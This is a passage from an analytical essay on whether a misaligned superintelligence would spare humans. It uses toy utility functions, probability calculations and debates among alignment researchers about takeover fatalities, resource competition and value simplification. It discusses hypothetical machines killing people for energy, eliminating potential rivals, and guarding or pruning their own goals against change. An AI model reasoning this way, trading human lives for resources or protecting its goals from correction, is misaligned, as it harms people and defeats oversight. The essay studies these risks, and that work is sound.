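Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, made this argument in reply to Soares. He meant a very small amount of kindness, enough for a machine to make a trivial effort on behalf of a weaker species but not a large sacrifice. He argued that the messier a machine's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. If a machine has a trillion separate fragments of preference that aren't closely correlated, each one is another chance for the machine to be slightly kind.

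Suppose a machine has n goals, and each has the same probability p of being kind, independently of the others. The chance that a particular goal is not kind is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them is kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one kind goal is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion, a machine with a hundred goals has a chance of about 10⁻¹³, which is a hundred times the chance for a machine with one goal but still negligible. If p is one in a million and the machine has a million goals, the chance is about 63%.

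| Chance that each goal is kind | 1 goal | 100 goals | 1 million goals | 1 trillion goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

"Zero relevance" is too strong in general, because the number of goals, n, matters a lot as it approaches 1/p, though it makes no practical difference while it is far smaller than that. Yudkowsky's examples go up to a thousand goals, while Christiano has a trillion fragments in mind, but they disagree even more about p.

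Having more goals also reduces the weight of each, so one kind goal among a million equally weighted ones has a millionth of the total. If each goal has probability p of being kind, the average share of the weight on kind goals is p however many goals the machine has. Having many goals replaces a tiny chance of a completely kind machine with a much better chance of a slightly kind one, which helps people only if slight concern is enough to change what the machine does.

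### What would make p so small?

Yudkowsky compares the chance of an AI having a kind goal to the chance that monkeys at typewriters produce Shakespeare. He says a hundred attempts are no better in practice than one. Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with 27 keys, one for each letter and one for the space. The chance that it types "to be or not to be" in 18 keystrokes is 1/27¹⁸, or about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁶. With a hundred monkeys, the chance that at least one types it is about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁴.

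He uses the same comparison against people who expect AI models to have human values because the models learn from human writing. Monkeys that chose each letter based on which letters usually follow each other in English would be more likely to produce Shakespeare, but would still have effectively no chance. If a monkey had a one-in-ten chance of getting each character right, it would be about 58 million times more likely to type the phrase, but its chance would still be one in a billion billion.

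We can calculate the monkey's chance of typing the phrase because we know the number of keys and the length of the phrase. Nobody has a similar count for the goals that training produces. The comparison shows that an event can become much more likely and still be very improbable, but it doesn't show that kindness is such an event.

Yudkowsky thinks the target is long and exact, like a line of Shakespeare, because he sees human value as fragile. He has argued that it has several dimensions and that losing only one could leave the future worthless. Suppose a goal has to get 15 separate details right to produce a flourishing civilization, with a one-in-ten chance for each. Then p is 10⁻¹⁵. Christiano's target is much easier to hit, since he wants only a little concern for creatures that already exist. If that took six such details, p would be 10⁻⁶. These numbers are invented, but they show how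 two people could agree about how training works and still disagree about p because they have different targets in mind.

### When the chances are not independent

The formula also assumes that each goal has an independent chance of being kind. But an AI's goals would all come from the same training, so they may well be all kind or all unkind.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that training makes kindness fairly natural, so that each goal has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being kind, and a 90% chance that it makes kindness impossible. Averaged over both cases, each goal still has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind. But a machine with a million goals now has only about a 10% chance of having at least one kind goal, instead of 63%. Having a billion goals wouldn't improve that chance, because extra goals can't help if training has made kindness impossible.

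Christiano's argument allows for this, since he says the number of chances depends on how weakly the preferences are correlated. His evidence that preferences can be diverse is that human preferences vary a great deal, both between people and within each person. That is some reason to expect the same of other minds, but a trained model might have far more uniform goals.

### The evidence from humans

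People are also Christiano's main evidence about p. They kill cows to get things they want, but he thinks they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He estimates that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak creatures existed. This concern evolved without any deliberate effort to produce it, and he sees almost no selection pressure against very small amounts of it. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that the fraction for an AI would be less than a trillionth. He found it striking that anyone could be so sure that AI would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species observed so far.

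One objection is that people look for kindness in other minds because they are kind themselves, and so overestimate how common it is. Christiano agrees that people who expected AI to like art because they do would be generalizing from a human peculiarity. But he argues that any civilization that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, even if the civilization wasn't kind itself.

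Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. In Christiano's summary, early humans needed to trade favors but weren't clever enough to track favors and kinship exactly. Their neighbors were usually allies. They used empathy to predict one another, and they developed religions and a belief in objective morality. Christiano takes Yudkowsky to conclude that aliens might have about a 5% chance of being kind, and AI systems practically none.

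A list like this can make kindness look rare or common, depending on how the accidents combine. Suppose there are ten, and each independently has an even chance of happening to a given species. Then 99.9% of species will have a little kindness if any one accident is enough, but only 0.1% will if all ten are necessary. Christiano thinks each accident on Yudkowsky's list adds something on its own, in which case a longer list makes kindness look more common. Other species and AI systems would have different lists. For example, developers train AI systems to do things people like and to imitate people, who are often kind.

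The argument from Yudkowsky's side that Christiano found most convincing is that evolution shaped humans before they were very intelligent, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept shaping them at the same pace afterward. Developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable, so training could remove any kindness they have. But Christiano thinks this would happen only if being kind was a real disadvantage during training.

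Soares doubts that the human case counts as an example. He thinks people who care about another species usually also want to change it, so their concern isn't simply for what that species wants.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue about artificial superintelligence, discusses both humans and today's language models. An optimist asks how anyone can expect a callous superintelligence by default despite so much contrary evidence, but the narrator still expects one. According to the commenter who discussed Amodei's essay, the reason is that current models don't choose actions purely by their expected results, but future systems will, because doing so works. If so, the varied motivations Amodei describes may reveal little about p for those later systems.

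### How confident anyone can be

The exchange between Soares and Christiano included rough numbers for the argument from the human case. After seeing one kind of mind that cares a little about others, one might start with about a 50% chance that the next kind will too. Considering how much human kindness depended on accidents of human history might lower this to 10%, but not to 0.1%. Christiano said that arguments against AI kindness could bring him to 50% or somewhat lower, but that an estimate near zero "seems like a joke". He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and that humanity should try hard to avoid one.

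Soares moved slightly in Christiano's direction. He came to think there was at least a 1-in-1,000 chance that an AI with uncontrolled goals would keep people around and alter them to suit itself, instead of killing them. He still expected most ways of caring about weaker creatures to end badly for people, but said he wasn't sure he was more than 90% confident of that.

Suppose somebody who has heard both sides thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 10⁻¹⁵ and a 10% chance that it is 10⁻⁶. For a machine with a million independent goals, the chance that at least one is kind is then about 6%, and nearly all of that comes from the larger value of p, which she thinks is probably wrong. To bring the chance below one in a thousand, she would have to be more than 99.8% sure of the smaller value, and a comparison with typing monkeys can't justify that much confidence.

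## When does a small concern for human welfare change what an agent does?

If a machine has a slight concern for people, whether it helps anyone depends on how it spends its resources, so two machines that give people the same tiny weight can treat them very differently.

### Four ways to divide the same resources

Each of the four hypothetical agents below controls one unit of resources and divides it between paperclips and people. The share p goes to paperclips and the share h goes to people, so p + h = 1. All four agents are coherent, since each maximizes expected utility. In each utility function, the part about people includes the number 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

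The first agent's utility function is

U = p + 10⁻⁹h

If the agent moves a small amount of resources from people to paperclips, the paperclip term rises by the full amount and the welfare term falls by a billionth of it. This stays true however much the agent has already moved, so it keeps going until people have nothing. Economists call this a corner solution, meaning an optimal allocation that gives nothing to something valued. Raising the weight on welfare from 10⁻⁹ to 0.9 would still leave people with nothing, while raising it to 1.1 would give them everything.

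The second agent uses natural logarithms:

U = (1 − 10⁻⁹) ln p + 10⁻⁹ ln h

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of the resources spent on something adds the same amount of utility, so a little extra adds less the more the agent has already spent on it. If p and h are the shares of resources spent on paperclips and people, extra spending adds (1 − 10⁻⁹)/p per unit for paperclips and 10⁻⁹/h per unit for people. The agent does best when these are equal, which happens when people get a billionth of all resources (h = 10⁻⁹).

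Only the logarithm makes the share equal the weight. If the agent maximized √p + 10⁻⁹√h instead, people's share would be about 10⁻¹⁸, or a billionth of a billionth. The logarithm is also undefined at zero, so the second agent's function assigns no value to the outcome in which people get nothing. Replacing ln h with either ln(h + 10⁻¹⁰) or ln(h + 10⁻⁸) gives that outcome a value, but people then get about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the first case and nothing in the second.

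The third agent cares whether people have enough:

U = p + 10⁻⁹ if h is at least c, and U = p otherwise

Here c might be the resources people need to survive. By its own standards, the agent gains nothing from giving them less than c and nothing extra from giving them more. So it provides exactly c when c is less than the benefit, 10⁻⁹.

The fourth agent can nearly get its fill of paperclips:

U = 1 − e^(−50p) + 10⁻⁹h

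The paperclip part can never exceed 1, and it gets within 1% of that once the agent has spent about 9% of its resources on paperclips. When the agent has spent a share p on paperclips, their marginal value is 50e^(−50p). This falls to 10⁻⁹, the marginal value of spending on people, when p = ln(5 × 10¹⁰)/50, or about 0.49, so people get the remaining 51%. Cutting their weight by a factor of a thousand would reduce their share only to 37%. But if the 50 in the formula were a 20, people would get nothing, because the marginal value of paperclips would still be about 4 × 10⁻⁸ when the agent had spent everything on them.

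So people end up with nothing, a billionth, just enough or half, depending on the shape of the terms, which the coherence axioms don't restrict. The first agent, like the machine that spent its whole $1,000 on wire, cares about more than one thing but behaves single-mindedly. Even with a hundred linear terms, it would put everything into whichever thing gave it the most utility per unit.

### The sunlight that reaches Earth

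In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes the claim, made by some people who favor rapid AI development, that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Suppose a machine surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that captures the star's light. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a hole and give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give people $77 just because he is rich.

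If the unit of resources is the Sun's output, the four agents compare with this figure as follows.

| Utility function | People's share | Compared with Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| p + 10⁻⁹h | 0 | nothing |
| (1 − 10⁻⁹) ln p + 10⁻⁹ ln h | 10⁻⁹ | about twice as much |
| p, plus 10⁻⁹ if h is at least c | c, if c is below 10⁻⁹ | the same, if c is Earth's sunlight |
| 1 − e^(−50p) + 10⁻⁹h | 51% | about a billion times as much |

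Yudkowsky later stressed that his argument covers only machines that don't care about people. Arnault could easily buy a $77 cookie, so whether he does depends far more on whether he wants one than on how much money he has. This seems right, but caring isn't always enough, since the first agent does care about people and would still leave them without sunlight.

He added that if a machine wanted to keep people alive, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. This counts only the energy their bodies burn, and growing food takes much more. An agent like the third one would give up that fraction of the Sun's output even if it valued human survival at only a trillionth of a unit.

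A machine that values a good year of human life at a billionth of a paperclip would not spare the energy to keep a person alive if it could use that energy to make paperclips. A human body uses about 3 billion joules in a year. If a steel paperclip takes roughly 20,000 joules to make, the same energy would make about 160,000 paperclips. When energy limits how many paperclips the machine can produce, it would spare even the energy for one person's body only if it valued a good year of that person's life at more than 160,000 paperclips.

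People might instead hope to trade for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labor to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns alone, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will go on existing whatever happens. After cars arrived, many horses were no longer kept because their work was worth less than their feed. Ricardo's law doesn't show that people could use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could with the same light.

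Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that a real machine would resemble the fourth agent, which tires of paperclips and may look like the most hopeful of the four. If training produces a utility function with a hundred pieces, he thinks at least one will probably always increase with a bit more energy, and one is enough for the machine to want all of the Sun's energy.

To see why, give the fourth agent a third interest, in staples, and let s be the share it spends on them:

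U = 1 − e^(−50p) + 10⁻⁶s + 10⁻⁹h

The agent now spends about 35% on paperclips and 65% on staples. People used to get just over half and now get nothing, because a unit spent on staples is always worth a thousand times as much to the agent as a unit spent on people. Such a change would affect the second agent less. If its utility gained a separate logarithmic term for staples, people would still get a share proportional to their weight.

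### Delay, conflict and rival machines

A machine that spared people might give up more than sunlight. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a machine with no interest in people would have several reasons to get rid of them. It could burn the biosphere for energy. He recalls, without rechecking the calculation, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight on it for a day. The machine could use that energy to send out probes sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a rival.

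In a comment on the same post, Christiano asked for numbers. He guessed that killing people would gain a machine between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing them would mainly cause delay, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck Earth's environment, but he thought keeping the planet livable would slow the machine by closer to a month than a year. As for a rival, he thought even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant pointed out that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with the people's own bodies.

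*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives similar estimates. The delay would probably be less than a month and lose well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving Earth's environment, and running copies of their brains on computers might take only a trillionth. A machine with a very small concern for people might therefore keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. The third agent would do the same if its threshold, c, required only that people survive.

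To get these fractions, Christiano and Redwood Research divide by everything the machine might ever control, which could include the energy of a great many stars, while Yudkowsky divided by the Sun's output. The difference matters if the machine would give up only a fixed amount for people. Suppose the third agent would give up a billionth of the Sun's output to save humanity. When it controls only the Sun, it is willing to leave the hole in its shell. If it can expand to a billion similar stars, a delay that loses it a billionth of its total resources loses it the equivalent of a whole star, which is a billion times more than it is willing to give up. The second agent would still accept the delay, because it gives people a billionth of whatever it has.

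An impatient agent could also be unwilling to accept the delay. If it values everything it gets a year later 10% less, waiting a month loses it nearly 1% of the total value. That is about nine million times what an agent would give up if its concern for human welfare were worth a billionth of the total. Such an agent would accept a month's delay only if its discount rate were below about 0.0000012% a year.

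Redwood Research mentions competition as another possible problem. Several AI systems might be racing to expand, and one that stopped to protect people could lose ground. Christiano notes that expanding a few days faster hardly changes the total resources eventually available, but can greatly change who gets them. If sparing people gave a machine an extra 1% chance of losing half of its eventual resources, its expected loss would be 0.5% of them, or five million times a billionth. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one system could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

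People might also be a party to the conflict. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that humans would fight back, so they are unlikely to die just as a side effect of rapid industrial growth. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. A machine with a slight concern for people would then have to weigh that concern against the risk of losing a war, which is much worse for the machine than a month's delay.

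A machine might also never get around to helping. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting the environment or honoring gods they don't believe in. But people and organizations rarely attend to very small priorities unrelated to whatever else they are doing, because even a small task takes some attention. Redwood Research thinks a machine in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might attend to such priorities better than people do. Redwood estimates a combined chance of about 20% that a small motivation would fail for these reasons.

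### A small term and a missing one

The first agent gives people a weight of a billionth and treats them just as it would if their weight were zero. If the term for people were removed from the other three agents, people would lose everything they get from them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how bad a missing term is in general.

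In the model, a person cares about L features of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The person's utility strictly increases with every feature. The world has limited room for all the features together, and more of any feature uses up some of that room. Each feature also has a minimum value. The robot's objective strictly increases with each feature it mentions, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective for as long as it can.

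Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a fixed state, every feature the objective leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose the objective leaves out human welfare, and welfare is still above that level. The robot could then lower welfare slightly and use the freed resources to make more paperclips, which would score higher on its objective, so the world can't have settled yet. The proof works whatever the shape of the robot's objective, as long as more paperclips are always at least slightly better.

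This isn't always bad for the person. Someone who values apples and oranges equally, and can get either for the same price, loses nothing if a robot replaces all the oranges with apples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the person does lose. It requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The person's utility will then fall below any given level, if the minimum possible value of some neglected feature is low enough.

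Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this condition to hold. For example, let p and h now measure paperclips and human welfare relative to today, so that both start at 0. Raising one by some amount means lowering the other by the same amount. The person's utility is

−e^(−p) − e^(−h)

which is −2 at the start. However many paperclips the robot makes, they can never add more than 1 to this. If welfare can fall to −3, the person loses about 19 on that side, and if it can fall to −10, about 22,000.

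The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they tell the system to maximize only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers would do best with 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. The system maximizes its objective with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total utility of about 14.1. As the system moves toward that point, total utility first rises, then levels off and falls, so the designers might think for a while that the system was working.

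These theorems don't apply to an agent with a small term for people, because its objective includes them. They also don't apply to a machine that wants one paperclip on a desk and is indifferent to any more, because its objective doesn't strictly increase. In this model, people always end up at the floor if an open-ended objective leaves them out. Including them makes a better result possible but doesn't guarantee it, as the first agent shows.

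Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider remedies. One is to require the robot to keep every feature outside its objective at its present level. This robot resembles the third agent with c set at whatever people have now, and in the model any progress it makes toward its objective is also good for the person. But it is hard to get a robot to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. Another remedy is for the person to keep revising the objective, which can work if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

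### What does the term refer to?

So far h has stood for resources that go to people, without asking what counts as helping them. Soares and Yudkowsky take up this question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish between giving a machine all human values at a low weight and giving it only some of them. In the first case, human values could still shape part of the future once the machine's other values were close to saturated, as they do with the fourth agent. For the second case, they imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty. It would repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't think this is likely, but it shows the same pattern as the recommendation system, with novelty as the neglected feature.

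They then suppose that a machine does pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on it. They list several things this could mean:

- The machine grants every wish within a small budget, and somebody soon wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It satisfies people's wishes for spite and revenge along with their wishes for love and joy.
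- It holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations and expect that a real machine would never get this far. They argue that many different preferences would count as caring a little about people, and that few of them would leave people well off.

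Other preferences could also distort a concern for people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still use advanced technology to remove parasites that cause terrible pain. Similarly, *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a machine that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them.

A change to the second agent shows how little distortion this takes. Suppose its small term counts edited people as well as ordinary ones, and it gets 0.1% more from each unit of resources spent on edited people. If e is the share it spends on them, then

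U = (1 − 10⁻⁹) ln p + 10⁻⁹ ln(h + 1.001e)

The agent still sets aside a billionth of its resources for the small human-welfare term, but it spends all of that on edited people. Ordinary people get none of the share that seemed to be theirs. Preventing this would require a term in which edited people are a poor substitute for the people who already exist.

Soares made a similar point about himself in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but he would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship, because that fits better with his other values. A machine might likewise have a real but slight wish to help people, yet spend its resources on something similar that it likes better.

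### Consulting the people concerned

Christiano replied that people don't ordinarily try to be kind this way. If the creatures they are trying to help hate the proposed help, they usually try something else. He thought that some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but that most people would ask the creatures, find that they didn't want to die, and leave them alive. By kindness he meant caring a little about whether the existing cows get what they actually want, and no number of improved, cow-shaped objects would satisfy that concern. He also thought that respect for a creature's preferences usually includes some respect for its autonomy, so an agent could avoid killing it without working out what it would want after ideal reflection.

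If a machine's concern for people meant that it consulted them first, it would avoid many of the bad outcomes on Soares and Yudkowsky's list. People would object in advance to living by the values of the 2020s forever, giving up their share to nematodes, or being replaced with edited versions of themselves. Consultation protects people less well when they ask for something that turns out to harm them. Soares worried about this, giving the example of teenagers with foolish philosophies who might commit themselves permanently if they had the power. Another participant answered that someone afraid of harming an alien species in this way could leave the aliens alone. That seems a good answer if people mainly want to survive, though it wouldn't give them the benefits a superintelligence could provide.

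Another objection was that this kind of concern might not survive reflection. One reader expected that after enough thought he would stop giving special consideration to existing beings and instead favor whichever possible beings seemed best. Another loathed factory farming and would spend a large part of his own resources to end it, but he wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. Christiano doubted that people would give up 99% of their kindness toward existing creatures if they had time to reflect. Nobody in the discussion had direct evidence about what people or machines would conclude.

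Soares and Yudkowsky accept that a machine could in principle have a goal defined by what people are trying to do, without anyone listing all human values. Such a goal would be close to what Christiano describes. But they doubt that current training methods can produce it, because the machine would still need the right idea of who counts as human and what they want.

A participant asked Christiano why a machine that gave a trillionth of its resources to protecting weak creatures couldn't give another trillionth to enjoying the suffering of its enemies. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was arguing against the claim that it would be indifferent to people and use them only for their atoms. If sparing people takes as few resources as he thinks, a slight preference for or against their survival could be enough to decide whether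 they live.

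## Do other pressures reduce an agent's goals to a few simple ones?

A machine's slight concern for people can help them only if the concern remains once the machine is powerful. Becoming coherent gives the machine no reason to lose that concern, but other pressures might remove it. The machine might find a simpler description of what it wants, think harder about what it means by "people", edit its own code, or be outcompeted by machines that use no resources to help anyone. If any of these pressures reliably left capable machines with a few simple goals, the argument that such machines will be single-minded would have a premise that the coherence theorems don't provide.

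### Turning many values into one

Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes one process that could reduce an agent's goals to a few simple ones. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to see them as special cases of simpler values that apply more widely. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

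Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about welfare. They then treat their other values as ways to increase it, so someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may start lying whenever that would increase welfare.

Ngo describes agents as trading off simplicity against conservatism, his term for keeping the values they already have. He warns against generalizing too quickly from moral philosophy, because people rarely feel an urge to systematize anything other than morality. For example, few people try to derive their taste in food from a general principle.

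He expects AI systems to begin with a mix of values that earned high reward in training, such as obedience, honesty, curiosity and appearing trustworthy. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often add penalties that strengthen this tendency, so training might merge several values into one. For example, a system that values curiosity and access to tools might come to value power over the world. Merging values can also broaden a concern for people. A system that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence toward other agents in general.

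A value that doesn't fit with the others is more likely to be discarded. Suppose a machine has ten values that each take 100 lines to describe, and a single 100-line principle comes to cover nine of them. The full description shrinks from 1,000 lines to 200, and the tenth value now takes up half of it instead of a tenth. Ngo suggests that a process favoring simplicity could then discard the tenth value. If that value is human welfare, the machine would be left with one simple goal that doesn't include it.

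The same kind of pruning could help people. Suppose a machine behaves well only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue something else. Its real goal rarely affects what it does, so training might remove that goal and leave a machine that acts directly on human values.

One commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would switch to valuing W just because W is a simple principle that generates all three. The agent could use W as a quick estimate and occasionally check the result against X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that loves Alice and Bob might try to improve the world economy to help them, but this gives it no reason to value the economy for its own sake. The commenter thought people make such switches because they forget which of their aims were only means to something else.

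Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone might think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, wrong to push a man in front of the trolley, and irrelevant whether they use a lever or their hands. These judgments conflict, and Ngo thinks people need something more systematic to reconcile them.

An agent does seem to need an answer, but the answer doesn't have to be simple. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can add an exception that determines which rule wins in a particular situation. Chess experts seem to learn this way, and their rules become more detailed and gain exceptions as they improve. An agent will end up with fewer values only if it, or the process that trains it, also favors simplicity strongly enough to outweigh conservatism.

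### How simple could a goal become?

In 2024 Ngo set out a more extreme version of the argument, without endorsing it, to show why someone might expect a machine to fill the universe with molecular squiggles (an outcome to which Yudkowsky himself gave odds of only about one in four). It has three steps:

1. Intelligence involves finding patterns, so more intelligent agents represent things in more compressed ways.
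2. The simplest goals score many small parts of the world separately, add up the scores, and apply over a very wide area.
3. If compression continues, an agent's goals will come to look like that.

A goal of making squiggles only in one room is narrow but hard to define exactly, because "room" is a human concept with many borderline cases. Physicists can give a much more exact definition of the region that a signal from here could ever reach. Ngo first suggested goals with no bounds at all, but revised this after Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate some requirements of rationality. Here, those requirements count slightly against the simplest goal.

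Ngo compares squiggle-maximizers to extreme hedonic utilitarians, who want to fill the universe with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and don't care whether human minds experience it. He reports that sympathy for this view is strongly correlated with intelligence, which he finds worrying. But people who like abstract arguments may be drawn both to intellectual work and to simple moral theories, so the correlation is weak evidence about how intelligence affects values.

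A critic objected that an agent can compress the description of its goal without simplifying the goal. Suppose a machine has to pick a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When it learns what even numbers are, it can describe its goal more briefly as picking an even number, but it will still accept the same numbers.

The difference appears only if the machine's options change. If it can choose numbers from 1 to 20, 12 fits the rule but isn't on the list. A machine that replaced its list with the rule has acquired a broader goal, while one that kept the rule as a summary of the list has not. So systematized values can look unchanged in training and lead to different behavior later.

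Ngo answered the critic with the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. Once they learn that the Earth is round, they can keep this goal only by imagining a world where the laws of physics are different and the photographs from space are faked. It would be much simpler to adopt a related goal, such as going into space or reaching the poles. He thinks something similar can happen when a concept turns out to be messy. A goal about "air" might become a goal about gases, because air is a mixture with no exact composition.

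Another commenter noted that more intelligent creatures also represent things that simpler ones can't. A dog's goals seem more complex than those of a single-celled paramecium, and a person's more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. Greater intelligence could therefore compress each existing goal while adding new ones, and the total complexity of the goals might grow.

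Ngo raised his own objections to the claim that intelligence compresses knowledge. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution still remembers many facts about animals because they are useful to have at hand, even though the ranger could in principle forget them and work them out again when needed. The theory gives those facts a better structure. Ngo therefore claimed instead that intelligence organizes knowledge under more basic ideas. This still puts some pressure on an agent's goals, since the agent has to resolve conflicts between them, but it can keep many of them.

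In *Value systematization*, Ngo also doubts that the simplest goals for a superintelligence would concern tiny objects. Simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses, and even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales. "Maximizing power" might be about as simple for it as any pattern of molecules, and "maximizing human flourishing" only slightly less simple. Ngo expects early versions of very capable AI to be more conservative about their values than people are, because artificial networks have fewer limits on size and data than brains do.

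### Unified values and consistent preferences

The philosopher Michael Smith gave a related account of reflection in *The Moral Problem* (1994), building on Bernard Williams. As Smith (2004) explains, Williams held that what an agent has reason to do depends on what it would desire if its desires conformed to certain principles of reason. Smith thought that a rational agent would also try to make its desires more coherent and unified, which it can do by finding a general desire that justifies its more specific ones.

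Suppose someone wants to visit a sick friend, help a neighbor move and send money to a cousin. A general desire for the people around her to do well would justify all three. On Smith's account, adding that desire could make her set of desires more rational, but it would also give her four desires instead of three. She might later drop a desire that doesn't fit the general one, but making desires more unified doesn't automatically reduce their number.

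"Coherent" means something different here than in the coherence theorems. Smith wants desires to support and explain one another, while the theorems' axioms only require preferences consistent enough for a utility function to represent them.

An agent can satisfy the axioms without having any unifying principle. Suppose an engineer flips a coin for each of 1,000 kinds of object, from teaspoons to thunderstorms. She then builds a machine whose utility is how many of the kinds that came up heads exist in the world. The machine ranks gambles by expected utility, so it satisfies all four axioms, but no principle explains why it values teaspoons and not thunderstorms.

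Such a machine is typical of those she could build this way. Its values form a string of 1,000 binary digits, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ strings shorter than 990 digits. So in any given coding scheme, fewer than one in a thousand of these machines has a description more than ten digits shorter than its full list of values.

A unifying principle doesn't guarantee that preferences will satisfy the axioms, either. Mr. Jones's preferences all followed from one simple rule, to choose whichever property won on more criteria, but they still formed a cycle.

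Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires unified desires. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, argues that rational deliberation need not make desires systematically justifiable. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, says that his book *The Moral Problem* wrongly explained what makes intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) open to rational criticism. He now looks for a better explanation in the nature of agency. Even if his original account were correct, it would describe what an agent ought to desire, and a machine might be very capable without doing as it ought.

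### Would an agent delete one of its own values?

One line of algebra captures Omohundro's reason for expecting machines to protect their utility functions. Suppose an agent's utility function is U, and it is considering replacing U with another function, V. Let A be the plan it would follow if it kept U, and B the plan it would follow after the change. If the agent is good at planning, A has the highest expected U of all the plans available to it, so

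EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

The agent can't gain from changing its values, as judged by its present ones, even if the change only drops a very small term. But this assumes that having a value takes no resources, that nobody else reacts to what the agent values, and that the agent controls how it changes.

Values take some memory and computing power. A commenter on *Value systematization* suggested that an agent could sensibly delete a value that its other values always outweigh. His example was a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. Because he would always lose more than he gained by killing, he might condition himself to stop wanting it. If a value occasionally outweighed the others, the agent could keep a version that became active only in those cases.

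Whether this applies to a small concern for people depends on the shape of the utility function. The machine gets a billionth of a unit of utility if people have enough to survive. If keeping them alive takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its resources, the concern is worth nearly the full billionth to it. The machine would delete the concern only if storing and consulting it used about a billionth of its resources, far more than a few lines of code would need.

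The machine with the utility function p + 10⁻⁹h gives people no resources, with or without the second term. Deleting that term would change its behavior only when it could help people without reducing p, as with the switch that kept the clinic open. If it never expected such a chance, it would be like Omohundro's machine, which deletes an unused part of its utility function to save storage. Such pruning can make a machine's preferences single-minded, but only if its behavior was already practically single-minded.

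Other agents may also care what a machine values. Suppose a rival distrusts a machine that cares about people and offers it 1,000 paperclips to stop caring about them. If the machine values a good year for all of humanity as much as eight paperclips, it will accept unless it expects that continuing to care would bring about more than 125 such years.

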